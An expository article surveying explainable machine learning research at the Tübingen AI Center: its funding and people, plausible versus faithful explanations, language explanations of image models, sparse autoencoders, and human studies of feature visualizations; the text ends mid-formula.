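# Explainable and interpretable machine learning research at the Tübingen AI Center

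## The centre, its researchers and the kinds of explanation they study

The Tübingen AI Center is a machine learning research institute in Tübingen, in south-west Germany. The University of Tübingen hosts it and runs it with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a campus in the town. Its groups work on subjects as varied as climate modelling, neuroscience and explainable machine learning. Researchers in explainable machine learning try to show why a trained model produced a particular output, or what happens inside the model. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody can tell why the network produced an output just by looking at them. Some Tübingen researchers have built methods that turn these numbers into sentences or pictures. Others have tested whether such explanations can be trusted, often with discouraging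 results.

### From a four-year grant to permanent funding

The centre began with a grant from the German research ministry, which in October 2018 picked Tübingen as one of four sites for new competence centres in machine learning, alongside Berlin, Dortmund and Munich. The ministry promised about 6.6 million euros for an initial four years, starting on 1 October, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018). Matthias Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning, coordinated the centre. His main theme at the time was robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change. He gave the example of a filter for violent images that a little pixelation can fool. Transparency was a lesser theme, but the university also said that the reactions of learning algorithms must be "predictable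 and transparent".

Permanent institutional funding replaced the temporary arrangement on 1 July 2022. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany* put the sum at nearly 20 million euros a year from the federal ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, about twelve times the yearly rate of the first grant. "Permanent" may be slightly too strong, since at the centre's celebration of its new status in July 2023 the state's minister-president, Winfried Kretschmann, spoke of ten million euros a year each from the federal and state governments "until at least 2028", according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *National Research Center for cutting-edge AI research in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023). By then the centre's stated goals included fairer and more interpretable decision processes, and explainable machine learning was among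 the topics its scientists presented that day.

The Tübingen AI Center now has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. Many of the group leaders hold their posts at other institutions, such as the Max Planck Institute or the newer ELLIS Institute Tübingen, so the centre is closer to a federation than to a university department. Its computing cluster has 430 active users from the centre, the university's separate Cluster of Excellence and the regional research consortium Cyber Valley.

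### Who belongs to it

Bethge and Philipp Hennig direct the centre, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute is co-director. Ulrike von Luxburg, who holds the chair for the theory of machine learning, sits on the steering committee. The faculty includes Matthias Hein, a professor of machine learning, and Wieland Brendel, who leads a group on robust machine learning at the ELLIS Institute.

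Zeynep Akata's position is less clear. According to Helmholtz Munich's *Zeynep Akata*, Akata was professor of computer science in Tübingen from 2019 to 2023 and since 2024 has been a professor at the Technical University of Munich and director of an institute for explainable machine learning in Munich. In a 2023 CV, Akata places both the Tübingen professorship and the research group, Explainable Machine Learning, within the Cluster of Excellence. Akata also sat on the Cluster's steering committee from 2021. The Cluster is a separate project, which the University of Tübingen's *Exzellenzcluster 2064* entry lists as running from January 2019 to December 2025.

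There is good evidence that Akata worked with the centre and received funding from it, but none that Akata held an office there. Akata's CV records 300,000 euros from the centre's Agile Research Funds for 2021 and 2022 and seats on two search committees for professorships at the centre, but no formal post. The entry *Tübingen AI Center* in the University of Tübingen's research database lists Akata as a contact person for the centre's project in the second half of 2022. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues' *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language* (2023) gives Akata's affiliation as "University of Tübingen, Tübingen AI Center". Almut Sophia Koepke, a co-author of that paper and a former postdoctoral researcher in Akata's group, now leads her own group at the centre.

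The centre has no single explainability programme. No group on its staff page has "explainable" or "interpretable" in its title, and much of the relevant research comes from labs that mainly study neuroscience, robustness or learning theory. This makes it hard to decide which papers belong to the centre. A workable rule is to count a paper if its authors list the centre as an affiliation or acknowledge its grant, and to label work by former members as such. Akata's papers from Munich therefore count as work by a former Tübingen professor, unless their authors name the centre or its grant.

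Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list the centre as their affiliation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a paper from von Luxburg's group, so it counts as the centre's work. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) list only the university in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, but they thank the ministry for the competence-centre grant. Brendel and Bethge are researchers at the centre, but their *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) does not count as the centre's work under this rule, because its acknowledgements name the German Research Foundation and an American intelligence research agency instead.

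The rule is generous in one respect, because researchers in Tübingen tend to have several funders at once and nobody can tell which grant paid for which result. The 2023 paper by Salewski and colleagues, for example, lists the centre's grant alongside money from the Max Planck Society, the Cluster, the European Research Council and a collaborative research centre on robust vision.

### Why this label?

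Suppose a network receives a photo of a bird and labels it "cardinal". It scored every label on its list, and "cardinal" had the highest score. Someone who asks why could get several quite different kinds of explanation.

One kind of explanation is a sentence such as "This is a cardinal because it is a red bird with a pointed crest and a black face." It uses the words a birdwatcher would use, and readers need no training to understand it. Akata's research on image models is largely about producing such sentences.

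Another kind of explanation is a heatmap, the usual way to display an attribution. An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts could be pixels or regions of a photo, or table columns such as income and age in a loan application. One common way to get the scores is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "cardinal" would change if one pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover parts of the photo at random, run the network again each time, and give high scores to the parts whose presence goes with a high "cardinal" score. Either method might produce a bright patch over the bird's head.

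That patch shows which region mattered but not which visual concept in it. The crest, the black face and the red beak are all on the head, and a user can't tell from the heatmap which of them counted. Salewski and colleagues start from this problem.

Concept-based explanations describe what a model responds to in terms of patterns people can name, such as "red beak", found in the model's internal activations. In one version, a researcher collects photos with and without red beaks, records the activations each set produces in some layer of the network, and looks for a direction that separates the two sets. The researcher then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the "cardinal" score. For example, "red beak" might raise the score a good deal and "sitting on a branch" hardly at all. A person has to think of the concepts, so this version misses any pattern the network relies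 on that nobody thought to name.

### What does this part of the network respond to?

Sentences, heatmaps and concept scores can all explain the network's decision about this one photo. Other research studies the network's components rather than the decision.

The component is usually a unit, meaning one channel or neuron in the network. Its activation is a number that depends on the input. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard design for image recognition, a channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, treat a whole channel as the unit and define its activation for an image x as the average over this grid, a(x). The question is then which images make a(x) large.

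A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The program typically starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise a(x), changes all of them a little, and repeats. For a unit in the bird network, the result might be a dense pattern of red feathers and beak-like cones. The process doesn't use the photo of the cardinal, so the unit would yield the same sort of picture if the network had just labelled a photo of a truck.

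A much simpler alternative is to run a large collection of photos through the network and keep those with the highest activation a(x), which are called natural exemplars. For the same unit, they might be eight photos of cardinals and one of a red pepper.

The argument for using synthetic images is that features occur together in real photos. Cardinals with red beaks also have crests, so one cannot tell from photos of cardinals whether the unit responds to the beak or to the crest. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to the whole face. An optimized image should, in principle, contain only what drives the unit.

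Plain optimization gives noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural, but those constraints may distort what a picture reveals about the unit. The picture also shows only what maximizes the function a(x). Borowski and colleagues point out that features which raise a unit to, say, 70 per cent of its maximum may never appear in it, and that some units respond strongly to several unrelated things. The Bethge and Brendel labs tested whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do.

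Explaining why the network labelled this photo "cardinal" requires finding out how much each unit contributed to the photo's score. Knowing exactly what a unit responds to is not enough, because even if it responds only to red beaks, the network may have reached the label through other units.

Everything described so far can serve as a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed after training for a model that was not designed to explain itself. Günther and colleagues study local post-hoc explanations. In their notation, an algorithm takes a trained model f and a single input x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). A heatmap of the cardinal photo is a local explanation. A feature visualization is post-hoc but not local, because it does not depend on an input x₀. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The alternative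 is to design a model whose workings people can follow from the start, as Brendel and Bethge did with an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the photo.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what caused the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Later work has kept using these terms.

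If most cardinals in the training photos were sitting at snowy bird feeders, the network might base its high "cardinal" score on the snow. The sentence about the crest and the black face would then be plausible but unfaithful, while a heatmap highlighting the snow would be faithful even though it looked like a malfunction. Anyone who judged the two explanations by how plausible they seemed would keep the sentence and discard the heatmap, and so miss the only warning that the network may fail on a cardinal photographed without snow.

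The sentence in this example is also true of the photo, since the bird does have a crest. It is easy to confuse an explanation's truth about the picture with its faithfulness to the network. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes, with written explanations that a program derives from a complete description of each scene. Those explanations are correct by construction and contain what a person needs to answer the question. A model that learns to reproduce them could still have reached its own answer in a different way.

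Written explanations are especially prone to this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common setup in which a separate text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce text that resembles them, but nothing guarantees that this text reflects the computation that produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because faithfulness can have legal consequences. Salewski and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the faithfulness of their sentences is hard to quantify because a pretrained language model writes them, and they do not claim that the texts are explanations.

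A heatmap that highlights the bird in an image looks plausible because people expect to see that, but plausibility alone is not evidence of what the network used.

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for an output, so they test explanations indirectly. The natural test is to paint over the snow, run the network again and see whether the "cardinal" score falls. This is sensible but not conclusive, because a photo with a painted-out background is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The problem also arises with models of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such models, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

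An explanation can be faithful but useless. For example, "The label depended on the pixels of the photo" is a faithful account of any image classifier. Günther and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be informative. Without an explanation, many different functions could have produced the label "cardinal" for this photo. An informative explanation narrows these down to a set that is less complex in a precise mathematical sense. Von Luxburg's group has proved theorems about when popular explanation methods do this.

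## Zeynep Akata's research on explaining image models in words

Akata's work on explanations in words began before she moved to Tübingen. Authaler (2021), in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, recounts how Akata, then a postdoc in Saarbrücken, approached the Berkeley professor Trevor Darrell during a conference break with a dataset and an idea. This led to a method that makes a network justify its label in a sentence. Her group in Tübingen later built benchmarks and datasets for such sentences. Most of this work shares a weakness of the original method, whose sentences can be plausible without being faithful to how the network reached its decision.

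### Teaching a network to justify a label

In the lecture *Explainability in Deep Learning Through Communication*, Akata (2023) illustrated the aim with a short dialogue about a photo of a bird. A user asks what type of bird it is, and the system answers that it is a cardinal because it has red plumage, a red beak and a black face. The user then asks why it is not a vermilion flycatcher, and the system answers that the bird "does not have black wings".

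The first answer has to be true of the photo and distinguish cardinals from other birds. "This is a red bird" would be true, but it also fits the flycatcher. A textbook definition of the cardinal would distinguish the species, but it would be the same for every photo, including those that don't show the beak.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to label an image and explain the label in words. They used 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird rather than to explain its label.

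A bird classifier, which is right about 84 per cent of the time, produces a numerical summary of a photo and predicts the species. A sentence generator receives both and writes one word at a time, computing a probability for every possible next word. One part of the training teaches the generator to describe the photo by raising the probability of the words people wrote about it.

The other part teaches it to mention what sets the species apart. The generator writes a sentence w of its own, and a separate text classifier, which has no access to the photo, estimates from w alone the probability that the bird belongs to the correct species C. That probability is the reward. "A red bird" would earn little because it leaves many species open, and adding "a black face" should earn more. Picking a word is a discrete step, so the researchers could not compute directly how a small change to the generator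 would change the reward. They used a standard technique from reinforcement learning instead, which raises the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward. In effect, training maximizes

log p(human sentence | I, C) + λ · E[p(C | w)]

where I is the photo, E is the average over sentences the generator might write, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

The text classifier named the right species for only 22 per cent of unseen human sentences. It still recognized the species from 59 per cent of the generator's sentences, compared with 22 per cent for a version trained only to describe photos. This comparison favours the full method, which was trained to raise this score. In a more independent test, two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences of five versions of the system for 91 photos. The full method had the best average rank, 2.78, and the others were between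 2.92 and 3.22. The advantage was slight, since the average of five ranks is 3. The version trained with the reward but not given the predicted species came last, behind the version trained only to describe photos.

The researchers also gave the generator wrong labels. When they labelled photos of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole "painted bunting", a very colourful species, the generator mentioned colours that were not in the photos. So its sentences partly reflect what birds with the given label usually look like.

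*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with a second network, the phrase-critic. The 2016 generator first produces 100 candidate sentences for a photo. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak", and an existing model finds the best match for each phrase in the photo, draws a box around it and scores it. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, boxes and scores into one score for the sentence, and the system keeps the highest-scoring sentence that is also fluent. The researchers trained the critic to score true sentences higher than copies with details changed, such as "black head" instead of "red head".

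Crowdworkers checked the results on 2,000 photos. Every phrase was correct in 62 per cent of the chosen sentences, up from 52 per cent without the critic.

The critic also produces the answer about the flycatcher. The system takes phrases typical of the other species, finds the one that matches the photo worst, and negates it. This compares the photo with the usual look of another species, but it does not test whether black wings would have changed the classifier's label.

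Hendricks, Akata and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model arrives at its output, from justification, which explains why the output fits the visible evidence. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. Akata drew the same distinction in the interview with Authaler. Judged as justification, the method worked as they intended, but readers may well mistake a sentence containing "because" for introspection.

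### Which sentences do people accept?

By 2021 several groups had built models that answer a question about an image and explain the answer, but each had its own way of judging the explanations. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, created a common benchmark. Akata was a co-author, though the paper acknowledges the Cluster's grant and not the centre's. The benchmark has three datasets with explanations written by people:

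- VQA-X, with everyday questions about photos.
- VCR, with questions about film scenes that need common sense.
- e-SNLI-VE, which the researchers assembled themselves. It has over 430,000 examples in which a model must decide whether a sentence is true of a photo, false, or impossible to tell.

For each model and dataset, crowdworkers judged 300 explanations. They first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The researchers' own model, e-UG, which joins an image-and-text model to the language model GPT-2, was the best of the four tested. It scored 68.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 62.8 for the runner-up and 79.3 for explanations written by people. Automatic scores, which compare the wording with a human explanation, matched the ratings poorly, and the best of them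 had a correlation of only 0.29 with human judgement.

The runner-up, RVT, generates its explanations with GPT-2, which works with little more than a list of the objects in the image. Raters still preferred them on average to those of two models that used the image itself. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's ability to learn to write convincing explanations "without much anchoring on the image". High ratings are therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, but we can learn very little from them about whether it is faithful.

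Another gap in the scoring is that raters saw only explanations of correct answers, because the benchmark treats any explanation of a wrong answer as false. If the snowy background caused a model's wrong answer, an explanation that identified this cause would get no credit, although that is the explanation the user most needs.

### Sentences that can be checked against the scene

Human explanations also vary in quality as training data, and some of those in e-SNLI-VE amount to "x because x". CLEVR-X, the dataset of computer-generated scenes by Salewski and colleagues, avoids this by generating explanations automatically. Its scenes contain coloured blocks, balls and cylinders, and each question comes with a small program that finds the answer in a list of the objects and their positions. The researchers run the program, record every object it picks out along the way, drop details that don't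 matter to the question, and put the rest into a sentence template. For example, when the question is how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball, the answer is "1" and the explanation is that a cyan cylinder is on the ball's right side.

This produced 3.6 million explanations for 850,000 pairs of questions and images, with a vocabulary of just 96 words. In a study, 134 crowdworkers chose the complete explanation over one with a missing object 92 per cent of the time, and the explanation that fitted the image over one that did not 93 per cent of the time. Their accuracy at spotting missing objects was lowest, at 77 per cent, when the question compared two counts.

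Salewski and colleagues then trained two existing models, PJ-X and FM, on the dataset. PJ-X wrote explanations closer to the reference sentences, scoring 58.9 on METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording, against 52.5 for FM. But it answered only 63.0 per cent of the questions correctly, against 80.3 per cent for FM. The explanation scores are not fully comparable, because each model's explanations counted only where its answer was right, and PJ-X may have been right mainly on easier questions. Still, a model that explains better clearly does not have to answer better. FM's full name, "Faithful Multimodal", can mislead readers, because "faithful" there means true to the image.

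### Putting a network's internal features into words

The other approach is to describe what is inside the network. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) did this for image models in *DeViL*, with funding from the centre. An image model processes a photo in layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers for each position in the photo. DeViL passes one such list through a small translation network, which turns it into an artificial prompt from which a language model writes a phrase. Training changes only the translation network.

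DeViL learns from three million web images with captions. These captions describe whole images, but DeViL is meant to describe a single position in a single layer. The researchers therefore left out random positions and layers during training, so that the translator learned to work with partial information. Without this step, the score on CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human wording, fell from 75.9 to 4.7 for captions written from a single layer.

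The descriptions become more specific from layer to layer. For a photo of a zebra, DeViL linked an early layer of one network to the word "pattern", a middle layer to "animal" and a late one to "zebra". It also exposed a known flaw in CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. DeViL linked CLIP's features to "pizza" where the photo contained only the written word, but did not do so for a network trained only on images. Dani and colleagues take this as a sign that the descriptions are faithful to the model, and it is encouraging, though anecdotal, evidence.

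Akata and her colleagues ran one standard test of faithfulness, on DeViL's heatmaps rather than its sentences. The heatmaps show where in a photo a given word is likely. The test removes the highlighted pixels step by step and records how fast the class probability falls, or adds them step by step and records how fast it rises. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses gradients, did better in five of six comparisons, but it had an advantage because it computes its map from the class score itself. The evidence for the sentences is how well they match human captions and human descriptions of units.

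Even when DeViL accurately shows that the word "zebra" can be recovered from a layer, later layers might not use that information. The language model may also add details that are common in captions but not encoded in the layer.

### Did any of these studies measure faithfulness?

None of these papers measured whether the sentences were faithful to the model's reasoning. The bird papers test whether a sentence is true and specific, e-ViL tests whether people accept it, and CLEVR-X tests whether it matches a known scene. Kayser and colleagues list faithfulness among the important questions for future work.

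A direct test would have to involve the model that made the decision, for instance by painting the cardinal's beak grey in the photo and checking whether the classifier's "cardinal" score falls. Checking that the sentence changes with the beak would not be enough, because the generator in the bird system has its own access to the photo's features and could describe the grey beak correctly while the classifier relied on something else.

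The painted bunting experiment comes closest to a test of this kind, and its result is discouraging. The generated reasons changed with the label, even though the photo stayed the same and the classifier had made no new decision. Since the generator can write reasons for a label the classifier never chose, it is not reporting the classifier's reasons.

### Sparse autoencoders: the work from Munich

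Akata continued her earlier programme after leaving Tübingen. In the abstract of a talk from Munich, *Interpretable Vision and Language Models* (Akata, 2024), she still promises models that explain why they did or did not choose a label. But Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) took the introspective approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, looking for nameable concepts inside CLIP. Akata, a co-author, was no longer a professor at Tübingen, and the paper's acknowledgements do not mention the centre.

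The difficulty is that a single unit often responds to unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. A common hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has units, so that each concept is a combination of units and each unit takes part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It receives the layer's activations as a list v of d numbers, and computes

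φ(v) = σ(Wₑ(v − b)) and v̂ = W_d φ(v) + b

Here φ(v) is a list of feature activations, up to 64 times as long as v in this study. The function σ sets most of them to zero, Wₑ and W_d are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and v̂ is the reconstruction of v. Training makes v̂ as close to v as possible while allowing only about 20 features to be active at a time. This limit encourages each feature to represent something that recurs across images, such as parrots. The features are learned without predefined concepts, and a person then names each one by looking at the images that activate it most.

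To judge the features without looking at thousands of them, Pach and colleagues defined a Monosemanticity Score, which is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For each pair of images n and m, a separate image model supplies a similarity s between −1 and 1. The feature's activations on the two images, a(n) and a(m), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, serve as weights. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

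MS = Σ a(n) a(m) s(n, m) / Σ a(n) a(m)

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The researchers can't have used that formula to get their results, because it would give a feature that fires on one image in a hundred a score of at most about 0.0001, and they report scores close to 1.

The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored up to 1.00. The average score rose only from 0.01 to at most 0.23 in the main comparison, so a typical feature is still far from representing a single concept. Allowing fewer active features raises the average score but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. With one active feature, the average score was 0.37, and the rebuilt activations captured 31 per cent of the variation in the originals. With 50, the figures were 0.07 and 75 per cent.

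To test the score against human judgement, the researchers showed crowdworkers the 16 most activating images for each of two features or units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 such pairs and 71 workers, the majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was close to chance, at 56 per cent, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90 per cent when they differed widely. This is decent support for the score as a measure of whether images look alike, which is what the workers were asked to judge.

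### Do measures of interpretability agree with one another?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores capture interpretability more generally. Their own measure is based on how well a description of a feature predicts where the feature will fire. They cut each photo into a four-by-four grid and had a model caption every square. A language model read the captions for five strongly activating photos, along with the feature's activation in each square, and proposed a concept. It then received captions for ten new photos, half strongly activating and half random, and used the concept to predict the activations. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

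The researchers computed this score and six established measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what theory predicts. For example, the sparser autoencoders had more overlap between their features, although in theory a good autoencoder has sparse features that point in clearly different directions. Neither the Monosemanticity Score nor the new score correlated strongly with any other measure.

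Chiaburu and colleagues give the formula for the Monosemanticity Score that divides by the number of pairs, which penalizes any feature that fires rarely. They appear to have used it, because in all nine combinations of image model and dataset, the autoencoder with the most active features scored highest and the one with the fewest scored lowest, the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found. The lack of agreement between the two scores may therefore be partly an artefact of the formula.

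Some disagreement would be likely even with the other formula. For example, one feature in the study responds to water. Photos of ducks, boats and beaches don't look much alike, so such a feature could have a low Monosemanticity Score even though "water" describes it very well and is a good predictor of where it fires.

Evidence that the new score matches human judgement is limited so far. Sixteen people did the same task as the language model for two features, and across 14 images the correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score may also result from a vague caption rather than from the feature. Only one of the three image models, SigLIP, is a vision-language model, so the study does not directly replicate the work on CLIP.

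All these measures concern what a feature responds to. Pach and colleagues also intervened on features to test whether the model uses them, which the research on sentences did not do. They inserted their autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that passes CLIP's image features to a language model, and set the value of one feature by hand. Given a blank white image and a request for a love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as they turned up the "pencil" feature. When they turned down a "knife" feature, LLaVA's description of a chopping board no longer mentioned the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

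They also set 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between LLaVA's word and the images that activate the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Random pairs of image and word score 0.19, and correct pairs score 0.28. This shows that the features can change what the model writes. However, the researchers set each feature to a fixed high value across the whole image, so it remains unclear how much a feature contributes when LLaVA describes an ordinary photo without intervention.

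## Tests of whether pictures explain the units of a vision network

Pach and colleagues named the features in CLIP by looking at the images that activated each one most, and researchers who study single units usually do much the same. This works only if people can tell from such images what a unit responds to. Starting in 2020, the labs of Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel tested whether they can. Natural images that strongly activated a unit helped people at least as much as feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimized to activate it. Both helped much less when the test photos produced slightly less extreme activations.

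### Which photo activates the unit?

Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiment on InceptionV1, an older image classifier also called GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant sees two photos in the middle of the screen and decides which one strongly activates a certain unit. Nine reference images on one side activate the unit strongly, and nine on the other activate it as little as possible. In some trials the references are synthetic images, and in others they are real photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. If the strong references all contain striped fur and one of the two test photos shows a tiger, the tiger is the better guess. The participant clicks on a photo, indicates how confident they are, and then learns the right answer.

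The ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time with natural exemplars, which are real photos, and 82 per cent with feature visualizations. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also almost four seconds faster with the natural exemplars. This surprised the researchers, who had included the natural exemplars only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people the gap was wider, at 91 against 72 per cent. People who knew how such networks work did no better than people who did not, and units that earlier researchers had picked as especially clear were hardly easier than random ones.

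The real photos arguably had an unfair advantage, since the test photos were also real photos with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on real images. That is a fair answer, but a participant can do well in this task without understanding the unit. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the right photo nearly every time.

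### Which part of the photo matters?

Feature visualizations are supposed to show what in a photo activates a unit, such as a dog's eyes rather than the whole dog. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021. They took a photo that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, trying every position. They kept the copy in which the square lowered the activation most and the copy in which it lowered it least, then asked participants to choose the one that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

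Five groups of 50 crowdworkers did the task with different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, or exemplars blurred outside the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants with no reference images could beat chance because some rules for guessing work for almost any unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is right 63 per cent of the time, and so is choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. Participants who saw feature visualizations scored only about four points higher than these rules, which ignore the unit. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the small advantage.

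The averages hide large differences between units. People did well on a unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, but they were at or just above chance on most units. The square is also imprecise, and if it covers the eye and half the face at once, even perfect knowledge of the unit may not help. Still, the experiment was a good test of the supposed advantage of feature visualizations over real photos, and no advantage appeared.

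### Do larger models have clearer units?

Both experiments used a single, fairly old network, and there was reason to hope that newer ones would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them should have to represent several concepts. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this hope in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the two-photo task with nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the values adjusted during training), and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

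They found no gain from scale. With natural exemplars, people were right about 80 per cent of the time whichever model the unit came from, and they did slightly worse on the most modern designs than on GoogLeNet. Natural exemplars again beat feature visualizations in every model where the researchers compared the two. One version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, had been trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input. Its feature visualizations helped more than those of the ordinary version, but still far less than natural exemplars.

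All these scores came from the easiest form of the task, in which the test photos are those that activate the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers then took test photos from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than 99% of other photos do. Even so, accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with feature visualizations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and the units that people had found easiest did not reliably stay easy.

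This is probably the most damaging result of the series, because most photos that a network processes are not extreme for any given unit. The activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the researchers had expected the unit to behave the same way at its extremes and below them. This counts against one possible defence of the pictures, which is that a unit responds to different things in the two ranges.

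### What the extremes leave out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a mathematical reason to expect such trouble. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal feature visualization shows the images that produce the highest and lowest activations, and gives both activation values. Their theorem concerns how well anyone can predict f(x) for other images from this information alone.

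The simplest case is an "image" with a single pixel whose value x lies between 0 and 1. The functions x and x⁹ both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first equals 0.90 and the second 0.39. Someone who knows only the extremes therefore can't tell whether the activation at 0.9 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. With two pixels, even linear functions have this problem. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest when both pixels are 0 and highest when both are 1, but when only the first pixel is 1, the first function equals 0.9 and the second 0.1.

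A crude strategy is to predict the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum for every image, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee anything better from the extremes alone. For every unit f and every method of prediction, there is another unit f′ with the same extremes and an image x for which

|f′(x) − prediction| ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

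up to an arbitrarily small margin. This holds for neural networks, and it still holds for functions that never fall as the inputs rise, such as x and x⁹. A guarantee is possible if the function is constant, or if it is a straight line with a single input, but neither describes a unit in a vision network.

The theorem describes the worst case, and feature visualizations may be much more informative for trained networks. Participants in the first experiment did learn something from the visualizations. But better optimization of the images can't remove the problem, since the theorem already assumes that the program finds the exact extremes of a unit's activation. A similar objection applies to natural exemplars, because they too show only the top of a unit's activation range.

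Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether a network processes feature visualizations the same way as photos. They used visualizations of units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". At every earlier layer, they compared the activations for a class's visualization with those for photos of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photos of the same class score 1 and photos of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means the network's response to a cat visualization resembled its response to a cat photo about as little as its response to a pizza photo would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

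A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because they respond to textures and edges that a synthetic image need not share with a photo. It is more of a problem in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The check covers only last-layer units in one network, but it suggests that the optimized image activates the "cat" unit through largely different processing than photos do. The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photos hardly changes. They recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them.

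### A score that needs no participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the two-photo task by comparing images.

The program relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look and that its developers tuned to human judgements. For a test photo q and a set of reference images E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. If E⁺ contains the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, the program computes

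Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

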